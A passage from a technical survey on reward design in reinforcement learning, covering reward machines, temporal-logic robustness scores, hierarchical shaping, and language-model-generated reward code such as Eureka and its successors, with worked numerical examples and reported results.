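The parcel machine gives a sparse reward, but its structure shows which states are closer to success. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this structure to compute a potential for shaping the reward without changing the best policy. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can make any proposition true at will, and solve it with value iteration, a standard planning method. Value iteration starts with a value of zero for every machine state, then repeatedly replaces each value with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, until the values stop changing.

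This calculation uses a discount factor of 0.9 and counts the reward of 1 as arriving one step after the delivery. Deliver has the value 0.9, Fetch has 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two terminal states have 0. (Toro Icarte and colleagues count the reward at the delivery itself, which would give Deliver 1 and Fetch 0.9.) With these values as the potential Φ and a discount factor of 0.99 in the environment, the shaping term 0.99Φ(u′) − Φ(u) gives the following rewards.

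| Event | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the parcel | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.81 | 0.081 |
| Entering the wet area before fetching it | 0 − 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Entering the wet area with the parcel | 0 − 0.9 | −0.9 |
| A step without progress before fetching | 0.99 × 0.81 − 0.81 | −0.0081 |
| A step without progress with the parcel | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 | −0.009 |
| Delivering the parcel | 1 + 0 − 0.9 | 0.1 |

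The machine and the two discount factors determine the bonus of 0.081 and the penalty of 0.81, so nobody chose them by hand. The penalty grows once the robot holds the parcel, because the robot then has more reward to lose.

Getting wet costs the robot as much reward as doing nothing. A robot that stands still forever before fetching the parcel loses 0.0081 on every step, which adds up to 0.81 after discounting, the same as the penalty for water. Both robots fail the task, and the shaping only penalises the wet one sooner. Changing the machine's discount factor would alter all these numbers and perhaps the speed of learning, but not the best policy.

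In their own version, Toro Icarte and colleagues use the negative of the value as the potential. In the coffee task, with both discount factors set to 0.9, the agent earns 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee and 1.0 for breaking one afterwards. Fetching the coffee earns no immediate reward, and the agent gains only because waiting with coffee earns 0.1 per step instead of 0.09. They call the reward for broken decorations unfortunate. The best policy is still the same, but an untrained agent gets an immediate reward for failing.

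With either sign, the shaping depends only on the machine state, so until the robot finds the parcel, every dry step earns the same reward whichever way it moves. Robustness scores, which measure how nearly a run satisfies a specification, can be used to reward steps that bring the robot closer to the parcel.

### What agents gained from the machine's structure

Toro Icarte and colleagues also used the machine to learn more from each step, by adding what they call counterfactual experiences. Suppose the parcel robot wanders to the door before it has the parcel. An ordinary learner finds out only that the door is no use yet. But the machine can compute what would have happened in every other machine state, so the learner can also store the step as if the robot had been in Deliver. It then learns the way to the door before it has ever fetched a parcel. Table-based Q-learning still converges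 to the best policy with these added experiences.

Another of their methods trains a small policy for each arrow of the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. This often speeds up early learning, but each small policy learns to reach its own subgoal quickly without accounting for what comes next.

The 2020 experiments used the algorithms of that time. The comparison agents also received the machine state as input, so any differences in results come from using the machine's structure and not from memory alone.

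| Task | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual experiences | One policy per arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four errands in an office grid | Slow | Quickly reached the best policy | Fastest at first, then stuck below the best |
| Ten crafting tasks in a larger grid | Hopeless | Good policies | Good policies quickly, often below the best |
| A simulated cheetah running back and forth between two points | No better than random | 9 laps | About 6 laps |
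| The same cheetah running to a distant point past four markers | Failed to learn reliably | Arrived in some runs | Best, in under 90 steps |

On the back-and-forth task, the ordinary learner still performed no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation. The cheetah with one policy per arrow reached each point at full speed and overshot it, while the one trained with counterfactual experiences learned to brake in time.

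These gains required more computing time. For ten tasks in a continuous world of moving balls, training took 3.1 hours with the ordinary learner, 23.4 with counterfactual experiences and 37.1 with one policy per arrow. The cheetah tasks again needed hand-chosen numbers, with a reward of 1,000 for each lap or for reaching the final point and a small penalty for force in the joints.

The results for automatic shaping are weaker. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that it helped most learners in the grid worlds but not in the continuous ones, and in the world of moving balls it made all the methods worse when they learned ten tasks at once. Camacho and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they combined shaping with an earlier form of counterfactual learning. It improved results significantly in two grid worlds but not in the world of moving balls, the only one of the three where they used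 deep reinforcement learning. Both teams used the negated potential, which may partly explain the weaker results.

All these experiments used error-free labelling functions. Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic for many real problems, and that it is unclear which state the machine should move to when a detector may be wrong.

### Tasks that never end

Some requirements, such as "keep patrolling the four rooms", have no last step. In temporal logic, this one becomes "always eventually A" together with the same formula for B, C and D. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) shows how an ordinary reward machine can fail on such a task. In its example, a robot patrols the corners of an office, and the machine gives a reward for each completed round. A loose electrical wire blocks the way between A and B. The robot can reach B by way of D and C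 and then retrace its steps, or it can try to fix the wire. Fixing it allows a shorter circuit, but the attempt destroys the robot with probability 1/5.

A rough calculation shows the conflict. If each stretch between neighbouring rooms takes 10 steps, and the robot makes its repair attempt at the start and the attempt takes no time, a safe round takes 60 steps and a short one takes 40.

| Plan | Chance of patrolling for ever | Expected return, γ = 0.99 |
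|---|---|---|
| Go the long way round | 100% | 1.21 |
| Try to fix the wire | 80% | 1.62 |

Under these assumptions, the repair is the better plan according to the reward for every discount factor, because even without discounting it yields more rounds per step on average (0.8 in 40 steps, against 1 in 60). The long way round is better according to the formula, since only that plan is certain to satisfy it.

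Jothimurugan and colleagues present a theorem that, for some specifications without a deadline, no discounted reward function can ensure that the policy that maximises the reward is also the best one for the specification in every environment. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history. Discounting favours early success, whereas a requirement that something "eventually" happen has no deadline. Such tasks also limit what an algorithm can learn from finite experience.

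Hahn and colleagues therefore extend the reward machine with omega-regular objectives, which are requirements on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, for example by whether certain transitions occur infinitely often. The designer marks these transitions as accepting. Among the policies most likely to take accepting transitions infinitely often, the agent seeks the one with the highest discounted reward. In the office, their agent patrolled and avoided the wire. The combination can also express preferences, such as collecting the mail before the coffee so that the coffee stays hot.

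A best policy may not exist when a reward is combined with a formal requirement. If a robot earns a reward for resting and must visit room A infinitely often, it can always rest one step longer before the next visit and earn slightly more. Hahn and colleagues therefore aim for policies that come as close as desired to the upper limit on reward.

To train with ordinary algorithms, they translate the combined objective back into rewards. The agent first collects the designer's rewards, with a small chance at each step of moving to a second phase. In that phase, each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ and gives a large reward f. They prove that this gives the right priorities if f is large enough and ζ is close enough to 1. How large f must be depends on how much less likely the next-best policies are to satisfy the requirement, which the designer doesn't know before training.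 In their nine case studies, f ranged from 10 to 500. The designer therefore still has to set f and ζ, but can strengthen the requirement by raising f, without rebalancing many terms. All nine studies used table-based learning with at most 1,254 states, so they don't show whether the method works with neural networks.

### Other ways to write the specification

Propositions in ordinary temporal logic can only be true or false, so someone has to write the code that derives them from positions, weights and names. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) give the example of a warehouse robot that must reach an object with a certain ID number and a weight below 10. With ordinary propositions, the designer has to write separate tests for the distance, the ID number and the weight, and often new ones for the next task.

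Olivieri and colleagues instead use a first-order temporal logic, in which the formula itself can contain expressions such as (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r². A general-purpose solver, which decides whether statements about numbers or other data are true, evaluates these expressions at every step, replacing the hand-written labelling function. As before, the compiler replaces each expression with a letter and builds an automaton from the resulting formula. The full logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every question about its formulas. Olivieri and colleagues therefore leave out the operators that relate a variable's present value to its next one, which they consider unnecessary for rewards.

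They tested the approach on a simulated car park, with four tasks of increasing difficulty and 20 training runs per method. Because the rewards were sparse, they combined counterfactual experiences with hindsight experience replay, a technique that stores a failed attempt as if the place where it ended had been the goal. Only the combination learned a successful policy on the hardest task, and it was the best method or close to it on the others. The solver replaces code, but it can't extract values from raw input. For example, it can check whether a weight is below 10 only if the state already contains the weight, so a camera image isn't enough.

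Other languages aim to be easier to read. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe SPECTRL, in which the parcel requirement takes one line:

(Eventually parcel; Eventually door) Ensuring not wet

The semicolon means "and then", and "Ensuring" applies to every step. *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks* (Zhao and Campos, 2021) describes a language for industrial control at Microsoft that is closer to English. Its goals begin with one of five verbs: reach, drive, avoid, minimize or maximize. "Drive" means getting a quantity into a target range quickly and keeping it there as much as possible. A compiler translates each goal into temporal logic, then into an automaton and a dense reward. Training continues after the agent has met a goal such as a minimum profit, so that it can do better. In the 2021 version, "then" and "until" were planned but not yet available,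 so an engineer could tell the parcel robot to reach the door and avoid the water, but could not tell it to fetch the parcel first.

A scenario-based program consists of small independent scripts, each describing one thing the system should or should not do. A script can request events, wait for them or block them. In *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues ran such a program alongside the training of Aurora, an agent that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. The program had one script, which blocked a third consecutive increase in the sending rate so that Aurora would leave capacity for other senders. Whenever Aurora chose a blocked action, it received a penalty instead of its usual reward.

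During training, violations fell from between 9% and 11% of steps to 0.34%. The agent eventually reached a similar reward level, but it needed about 40,000 rounds of training instead of 3,000. Yerushalmi and colleagues still had to find the size of the penalty by trial. Their script specified only one rule, so the penalty had to be balanced against the existing reward for fast transmission, which defined the rest of the task. Penalties below 2 failed to stop the violations, and penalties of 10 or more kept the agent from learning its main task, so they settled on 4.5.

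## Scoring how nearly a specification is met

A reward machine receives only true or false propositions, so it cannot distinguish a parcel one metre away from one thirty metres away. For requirements on distance, speed or tilt, a compiler can instead calculate by how much the robot misses a limit and base the reward on that amount.

Most methods of this kind use signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for quantities that vary over time. Its basic statements are inequalities of the form f(s) ≥ 0, where f computes a number from the state s. "The robot is within 1 metre of the door" becomes 1 − distance ≥ 0. A designer can limit an operator to a time window, as in "always during the next 20 steps".

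### The rules of the robustness score

The robustness score of a run is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. A program computes the score by starting with the innermost parts of the formula and working outwards.

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| f(s) ≥ 0 | f(s) |
| not *p* | Minus the score of *p* |
| *p* and *q* | The lower of the two scores |
| *p* or *q* | The higher of the two scores |
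| always *p* | The lowest score of *p* over time |
| eventually *p* | The highest score of *p* over time |

Suppose the parcel robot must get within 1 metre of the door at some step and must never drive faster than 1.5 metres per second:

eventually (1 − distance ≥ 0) and always (1.5 − speed ≥ 0)

| Step | Distance to door (m) | 1 − distance | Speed (m/s) | 1.5 − speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
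| 2 | 5 | −4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | −3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 3 | −2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The score for "eventually" is the highest number in the third column, −1, and the score for "always" is the lowest in the last column, 0.3. "And" takes the lower of these, so the run scores −1, meaning the robot stopped one metre too far away.

If the robot instead speeds up to 2.4 metres per second at step 3 and then brakes, so that the distances stay the same, the score for speed drops from 0.3 to −0.9, but the run still scores −1. An agent trained on this score gains nothing by slowing down as long as it misses the door by more than it exceeds the speed limit. *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (Singh and Saha, 2025) calls this the shadowing problem. The score also depends on only one of the ten measurements, and if the agent receives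 it at the end of the run, it cannot tell which actions helped.

The example also compares metres with metres per second. If a programmer records the distance in kilometres, the shortfall becomes −0.001 and the spurt determines the score. Dividing each number by its largest possible violation removes the units. In a 30-metre hall, with a robot that can reach 3 metres per second, the shortfall becomes −1/29, or about −0.03, and the spurt becomes −0.9/1.5, or −0.6. The speeding is now the worse violation, although the missed door was worse in the original units. The designer's choice of units or ranges therefore determines which requirement the agent attends to first, much as the choice of reward weights does.

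### HPRS: priorities in place of weights

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, avoid taking the minimum by splitting the specification into separate requirements and ranking them by class. Their method, HPRS, has three classes, shown here with the paper's main example, a car on a walled track.

| Class | Keyword | Requirements for the car |
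|---|---|---|
| Safety | ensure | Never touch the walls |
| Target (exactly one) | achieve, or conquer if the car must also stay there | Complete a lap |
| Comfort | encourage | Stay near the centre line, keep above a minimum speed, keep below a maximum speed, steer gently, change the controls smoothly |

Safety ranks above the target, and the target above comfort. Each requirement gets a score r between 0 and 1. A safety requirement scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The others score 1 if they hold and otherwise

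r = 1 − f(s)/l

where l is the lowest value f can take, so the score falls steadily to 0 at the worst possible violation. HPRS multiplies each score by the scores of all requirements in higher classes and adds up the results. With one safety score S, a target score T and comfort scores C₁ to Cₖ, this gives the potential

Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·(C₁ + … + Cₖ)

The agent's reward for a step from s to s′ is R + Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), where R is 1 if the target holds in s′ and 0 otherwise. For the parcel robot, staying dry is the safety requirement, reaching the door is the target, and keeping to the speed limit is the only comfort requirement.

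| Situation | S | T | C | Potential Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, halfway to the door, within the speed limit | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 |
| The same, at 2.4 m/s | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.70 |
| Dry, 90% of the way, within the speed limit | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.80 |
| The same, at 2.4 m/s | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.26 |
| In the wet area | 0 | Any | Any | 0 |

Both progress and speed now affect the reward at every step. Speeding lowers the potential more near the door because T multiplies the comfort score, and a wet robot has a potential of zero. However, the target doesn't strictly outrank comfort. A robot that is 70% of the way to the door and within the speed limit has a potential of 2.40, more than the speeding robot at 90%.

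Berducci and colleagues use the shaping theorem to prove that the potential leaves the best policy unchanged, which would make the comfort requirements irrelevant to that policy, since R rewards only the target. But the proof assumes undiscounted returns, and they trained with γ = 0.99, so the potentials don't cancel from one step to the next. Over a long run, the shaping terms amount to a reward of 1% of the potential at every step, so a comfortable ride does earn more. Their formula also doesn't set the potential to zero in end states, so a car that finishes its lap comfortably ends with a higher total than one that finishes badly.

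The comfort requirements changed the car's behaviour in simulation. When Berducci and colleagues included them, the car changed its controls smoothly on 70% of steps, up from 32% without them, and stayed below the maximum speed on 99%, up from 36%. But it stayed above the minimum speed on only 48%, down from 89%. HPRS does not rank the comfort requirements among themselves, so the designer cannot specify which should take priority when they conflict.

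### HPRS on benchmarks and model cars

Berducci and colleagues compared HPRS with each benchmark's original reward and with four automatic alternatives. Two use robustness scores, one for the whole episode and one for a sliding window of recent steps. The other two add up separate scores for the requirements, with either equal weights or weights that favour safety. The researchers trained ten agents per reward and tested each on 50 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent met all safety requirements and the target.

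| Task | Benchmark's own reward | Robustness, whole episode | Robustness, sliding window | Sum, equal weights | Sum, safety favoured | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 74% | 32% | 0% | 69% | 75% | 73% |
| Following another car | 97% | 12% | 0% | 73% | 81% | 99% |
| Landing a probe past an obstacle | 72% | 0% | 49% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Two-legged walking, flat ground | 99% | 45% | 0% | 40% | 43% | 96% |
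| Two-legged walking, holes and obstacles | 29% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 85% |

The whole-episode score failed as the five-step example suggests. On the rough ground, walkers trained with it stayed safe in 98% of episodes but never reached the end. HPRS was the only method that did well on all five tasks. Its advantage over a plain sum came from following and walking, since a sum with suitable weights did as well on the other two tasks. The comparison with the benchmark rewards is less clear for the lander, because Berducci and colleagues added the obstacle, which the original reward wasn't designed for. A simulated humanoid, added to the tests later, reached its goal safely in 74% of episodes with HPRS, compared with 99% with the benchmark's own reward.

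Berducci and colleagues also ran two of the policies on physical F1TENTH model race cars. The cars measured distances with a laser scanner and chose new controls ten times a second. During training, the simulator varied the car's mass, sensor noise and motor strength so that the policy would cope with a real car. One car drove smoothly round a 21-metre track, and another followed a leading car round a 13.5-metre one. The researchers show both on video but don't report how many attempts the cars made or how many failed. The policies can therefore transfer to hardware, but it's unclear how reliably.

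The designer no longer chooses reward weights, but still assigns each requirement to a class and sets its limits. For the car, these included a comfortable speed of 2.0 to 3.5 metres per second and a steering angle of at most a tenth of the maximum. The designer also needs a range for each quantity, because l determines how quickly a score falls. HPRS allows only one target, so it cannot express "fetch the parcel, then take it to the door" unless the designer adds memory to the state and builds both stages into a single measure of progress.

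### A smoother rule for "and"

Singh and Saha keep signal temporal logic but change how the scores combine. For "and", they replace the minimum of n scores with

(sum of the scores − δ · erf(μδ)) / n

where δ is the gap between the highest and the lowest score. The error function erf rises from 0 towards 1, so small gaps cost little and large gaps cost nearly their full size. The constant μ, which they set to 0.3, controls how soon that happens. They use the same formula for "always", across the steps of a time window, and with a plus sign for "or" and "eventually". During training, the agent receives a new score at every step, computed over the most recent steps.

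In the five-step example, combining the scores −1 and 0.3 with "and" now gives −0.62, and the spurt to 2.4 metres per second lowers the result to −0.95. The agent therefore scores higher if it keeps to the speed limit, even before it reaches the door.

The result can be positive even when the run violates a requirement. For example, a robot that reaches the door with 0.9 metres to spare and exceeds the speed limit by 0.1 scores 0.24. Singh and Saha accept this because a reward only has to rank behaviour, and an agent can learn from a specification it never fully satisfies. They also cite a proof that no rule for "and" can be smooth, always have the right sign, and return x when every score is x.

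A large gap between the scores causes a more serious problem. Suppose the robot never gets closer than 6 metres to the door, which gives a distance score of −5. Its total is −4.93 if it keeps to the speed limit, with a speed score of 0.3, but −4.83 if it speeds at 2.4. Speeding gives the higher total because the two scores are closer together. Singh and Saha prove that improving any single requirement raises the total, but only at the point where all the scores are equal. The designer therefore still has to scale the quantities to keep the gaps small.

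They tested the rule on six simulated robots, with a million training steps per policy (two million for the humanoid) and 100 test episodes. The hopper, a one-legged robot, had to exceed a speed of 0.5 at some point within 15 steps, and keep its height above 0.7 and its angle below 1 for 20 steps. The table gives the average distance covered.

| Robot | Minimum | Best of three other published rules | Singh and Saha's rule |
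|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 308 | 471 | 542 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 40.0 | 85.0 |
| Walker | 8.6 | −0.1 | 18.7 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 18.4 | 26.8 |

Policies trained with the new rule also met their safety requirements in at least 99 of 100 episodes. But the specifications require only a modest speed, not distance. On the ordinary robustness score, averaged over each episode, the minimum did about as well as the new rule on the hopper (0.68 against 0.69) and better on the walker (0.71 against 0.59). The swimmer scored 0.37 under both rules, although with the minimum it ended up behind its starting point. It could satisfy "eventually faster than 0.1" by wriggling back and forth. The new rule helped because it kept rewarding extra speed, which counts in the benchmarks but not in the formulas.

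Differences between training runs may explain part of the half-cheetah's gain. Singh and Saha elsewhere report a distance of 416 for their rule after the same million steps, which is lower than the best competing rule's 471.

The user chooses the inequalities, their thresholds, the time windows, μ and a second smoothing constant. The choice of thresholds can determine whether training works. In a separate test, the hopper travelled a distance of 20.7 when the threshold in the progress requirement was 0.5, but fell in every episode when it was 1.

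### Quantitative reward monitors

Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, keep the minimum and maximum but require every basic statement to have a score between 0 and 1. Their quantitative reward monitor is a finite-state machine with registers, which store running values such as the highest score so far. At every step, it gives a reward equal to the formula's current score times a weight. The number of machine states grows in proportion to the length of the formula, whereas the automaton underlying an ordinary reward machine can grow doubly exponentially. If the agent violates a safety formula, the monitor gives no more positive rewards for the rest of the run.

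Using a running score as the reward at every step can change the task. Suppose the parcel robot's formula is "eventually at the door", and the robot stops after covering 90% of the distance. The monitor stores 0.9 and gives it as the reward at every later step, for a return of 90 at γ = 0.99. If delivery ends the trip, the robot receives a reward of 1 only once, so stopping short gives a higher return than delivering the parcel. A larger weight doesn't help, because it multiplies both returns. Under Adalat and Belardinelli's definition, the agent sees the machine state but not the registers, so it may also be unable to determine the stored value on which its reward depends.

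On twelve tasks, they compared their monitors with hand-written rewards and with Boolean monitors, which give a reward only when the formula is true. They measured how much of the task the agent had completed at the end of an episode, averaged over all of training.

| Task | Hand-written | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
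| Swinging up a pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Landing a probe | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Taxi rides on a grid | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Crossing a frozen lake on a grid | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one on eleven of the twelve tasks. It beat the hand-written reward on three, one of them by only a tenth of a percentage point. The striking result on Acrobot doesn't isolate the effect of graded scores, because Adalat and Belardinelli also weighted the two monitors differently. They gave the Boolean monitor a weight of 10 for reaching the target height, and the quantitative monitor a weight of 50 for reaching it and another 10 for swinging fast. On the grids, distance was a poor measure of progress because it ignores obstacles and can draw the agent into dead ends.

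The user still chooses a weight for each formula and a measure of progress for each statement. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, for example, Adalat and Belardinelli scored balance as (0.209 − |angle|)/0.209, with the angle in radians, and gave it a weight of 4, compared with 2 for reaching the goal position. They concede that the advantage over a Boolean monitor depends entirely on how good these measures are.

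### Signal temporal logic inside a reward machine

In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use robustness scores to trigger the transitions of a reward machine. The machine tracks the order of the stages, and the formulas detect events that unfold over several steps, such as following another car too closely for ten steps. Partway through a run, a formula's final score may still depend on future steps, so their software computes lower and upper bounds on it. The machine can change state once a bound crosses a threshold. They prefer short time windows because the score of a formula with a long window gives little information before the episode ends.

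In one experiment, a cart with an upright pole had to move to region A on its left, then to region B on its right, and stay there. The machine paid 1 per step at first, 2 after the cart had reached A, and 10 per step in B. Some trained carts stayed on the left and collected 2 per step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore added a second machine, which ended the episode if the formula

eventually, between steps 100 and 200: always, for 300 steps: position < 0

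came true. Without it, some of the ten training runs stalled at a total reward of about 800, and with it all ten reached about 3,000. The designer had to anticipate or observe this failure before writing a formula against it, but the formula states openly what the cart must not do, which a changed weight would not.

They also trained agents to fetch a key and open a door on grids of increasing size, with five runs per method and size. On the largest grid, 12 by 12, their agents took 27 steps on average, while ordinary PPO agents took 926. However, the reward machine also rewarded picking up the key, while the ordinary agents earned nothing until they opened the door. Having the key and opening the door are each either true or false, so this result supports using a reward machine more than it supports using graded scores.

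The designer still sets the reward for each transition, the weight of each machine, the thresholds and the time windows. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues tested agents on a simulated motorway, where they should avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right lane. They tried several values for the reward for staying out of the right lane, and lower values made the agents keep to the right more often. The balance between the three aims therefore still depended on numbers that someone had to choose and test by training.

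## The case for letting a language model write and revise the reward code

An engineer who compiles rewards from a specification has to learn a formal language and still choose thresholds, ranges and time windows. A language model that can program could take over both jobs by turning the sentence directly into reward code and revising that code after each round of training. (Language models can write reward machines too, but the methods below produce ordinary code.)

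People often choose sensible quantities for a reward but give them the wrong sign or weight, as in the cabinet and lunar lander examples. This approach is well suited to correcting such mistakes, because a search program can try 16 versions of a reward in parallel and keep the one that trains the best agent. The result is still code that a colleague can read.

### Eureka and Text2Reward

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern that most later methods follow. They gave GPT-4 a task description, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot observes, and some general advice on writing rewards. GPT-4 had to return the total reward and, separately, the value of each term. The search then ran in rounds:

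1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. A program trains a policy on each function that runs without errors, and scores the policy by the task metric.
3. The program sends the best function back to GPT-4, with the values of every term and of the metric at intervals during training.
4. GPT-4 writes 16 revisions of that function, and the next round begins.

The feedback includes rules of thumb: GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function if the agent almost never succeeds, and should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping any term that barely changes during training. Each search had five rounds and 80 candidates in total. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task and reported the best, so each task took up to 400 training runs.

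Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the benchmarks' own, which reinforcement learning researchers had written, on all nine tasks in one suite and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in another. These 24 of 29 tasks are evidently the 83% on which the Eureka paper's summary says that Eureka "outperforms" human experts, so that figure includes ties. The human rewards had an advantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for them. Eureka had a larger one, because it selected among hundreds of candidates by the same metric used in the final comparison, and nobody searched for improvements to the human rewards in the same way.

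Giving GPT-4 only the metric, without the values of the separate reward terms, lowered the average score on the nine tasks by 28.6%. In another test, a search that started from the human-written reward instead of from scratch beat both that reward and the ordinary search on every task tried. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at building a reward from them.

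In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used human feedback instead of the metric. They gave GPT-4 the instruction, an expert's summary of the environment written as Python classes, useful functions and, in some tests, one example reward from another task. If the code crashed, they gave GPT-4 the error message, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. After training, a user with no knowledge of programming could watch a video of the agent and comment on it.

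On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, rewards generated without any feedback trained agents about as well as expert rewards, or better. The generated code did better on opening a cabinet door, where it left out the final stage, in which the robot steadies the door. This omission made the task easier to learn. Feedback helped most when the first draft was already good. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when GPT-4 had based its draft on an example, but helped less when it had written the draft without one.

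### How GPT-4 revised a reward for running

Ma and colleagues published several of GPT-4's revisions in full. One is for a task in which a simulated humanoid has to run as fast as possible, where v is its forward speed, h is the height of its torso and a is the overall size of its motor commands.

| | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Speed term | e^v | e^(v/5) |
| Height term | e^h | e^(h/10) |
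| Energy term | None | −e^(a/5) |
| Score on the task metric | 3.79 | 4.37 |

The feedback on the second-round reward showed that the speed term had risen from 1 to about 204 during training, while the height term had stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 concluded that the height term had little effect. It flattened both exponentials to balance them better and added a penalty for energy use.

The revision shifted the balance slightly towards torso height. Under the old reward, a torso that sank from 1.2 metres to 0.5 lost about 1.7 points, less than 1% of the speed term's value by the end of training. Under the new one, the same drop loses about 0.08 points, roughly 3% of the value the speed term would have at the same speed. The larger change is to the speed term, which an extra metre per second used to multiply by 2.7 and now multiplies by only 1.2.

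GPT-4's explanation of a revision can also be wrong. In another published example, where a robot hand must turn an object to a target orientation, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. When the speed ω exceeds 5, the code subtracts e^(−10(ω − 5)). That is 0.90 at a speed of 5.01 but less than 0.01 at 5.5, so the term penalises speeds just over the limit and barely affects higher ones. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, though some of that gain may be luck, since the search keeps the best of 16 candidates. Eureka selects rewards by their results, so a faulty term can survive even in readable code if the agent scores well and nobody checks it.

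### Tree search, specialised roles and cheap early tests

Much of the work since has tried to get more out of each training run. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises Eureka for building only on the best reward from the latest round. It arranges all the rewards tried so far in a tree and uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs, to decide which one to develop next. The search favours high-scoring branches but also tries little-explored ones. The language model then changes the structure of the chosen reward, adjusts its weights, combines it with another good reward, reasons over the history of its branch, or writes a deliberately different reward.

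They tested the method on 17 tasks, with 80 candidates per task in one suite and 512 in the other. For the seven tasks in the first suite, they report an average on a scale where training on the bare task metric scores 0 and training on the human reward scores 1. One task, opening a cabinet, distorts this average because the human reward barely worked there (0.11, against 0.04 for the metric), so any decent reward scores far above 1. The table therefore also gives averages without that task, calculated from the published results. REvolve, the third method, keeps a population of rewards and breeds new ones from it.

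| Language model | Tasks | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All seven | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | Without the cabinet | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | All seven | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.68 |
| GPT-4o | Without the cabinet | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.34 |

RF-Agent leads in every row, but without the cabinet its lead over Eureka shrinks from 0.42 with the small model to 0.15 with the large one. A cleverer search seems to matter less when the model writes better rewards to begin with.

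*R2E* (Chang, Liu et al., 2026) divides the work among three prompts for the same language model. An Explorer looks for new kinds of reward terms, a Guardian makes cautious repairs, and an Evolver combines good rewards. All three draw on a shared pool of the five best rewards so far, and the search shifts from exploring to refining over the rounds. With 80 candidates each, R2E averaged 2.49 on six tasks, RF-Agent 2.15 and Eureka 1.46. The cabinet task again inflates the gaps, and without it the averages are about 1.36, 1.26 and 1.13.

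Chang and colleagues also measured how the success rate changed with more rounds of candidates. On a task in which two hands pull the cap off a pen, it was 39% after one round of 16 candidates, 65% after three rounds, 90% after five and 92% after seven. Most of the improvement came within the first five rounds, or 80 training runs, but one round was far from enough.

Neither method makes a training run any cheaper, and Gao and colleagues concede that theirs does not reduce the need for repeated training. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, attack that cost directly, for robots that have to cross a crowd. They test rewards in three stages:

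- The first stage involves no training. A program applies each reward to recorded trips and checks whether it ranks them as simple rules do, with success above progress and progress above collision. This takes minutes.
- In the second stage, eight candidates go through 16 rounds of revision. Each round trains a small policy for only 8,000 steps, so the whole stage uses about a tenth of the steps in one full training run.
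- The third stage has three rounds of full training, with 10 million steps per policy. For eight candidates, that makes 24 full runs.

| Reward | Success | Collisions | Time spent in people's predicted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| EvoNav, first stage only | 90.1% | 7.6% | Not reported |
| EvoNav, first two stages | 92.9% | 5.9% | Not reported |
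| EvoNav, all stages | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

The first two stages account for most of the improvement in success, which suggests that much of the search does not need full training runs. Skipping those runs requires recorded trips and rules that rank the trips correctly, and the search also started from a simplified version of the hand-written reward. Robots trained on the hand-written reward collided more often than EvoNav's, but the last column shows that they cut across people's paths for little more than half as much of the time.

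### Judging by video

A success rate doesn't show how the agent succeeded, so *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback from a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. In this method, called RDA, the model splits the instruction into subtasks, scores each one from 0 to 1 from videos of the trained policy, and explains what went wrong. RDA selects rewards by these scores rather than by the benchmark's success measure.

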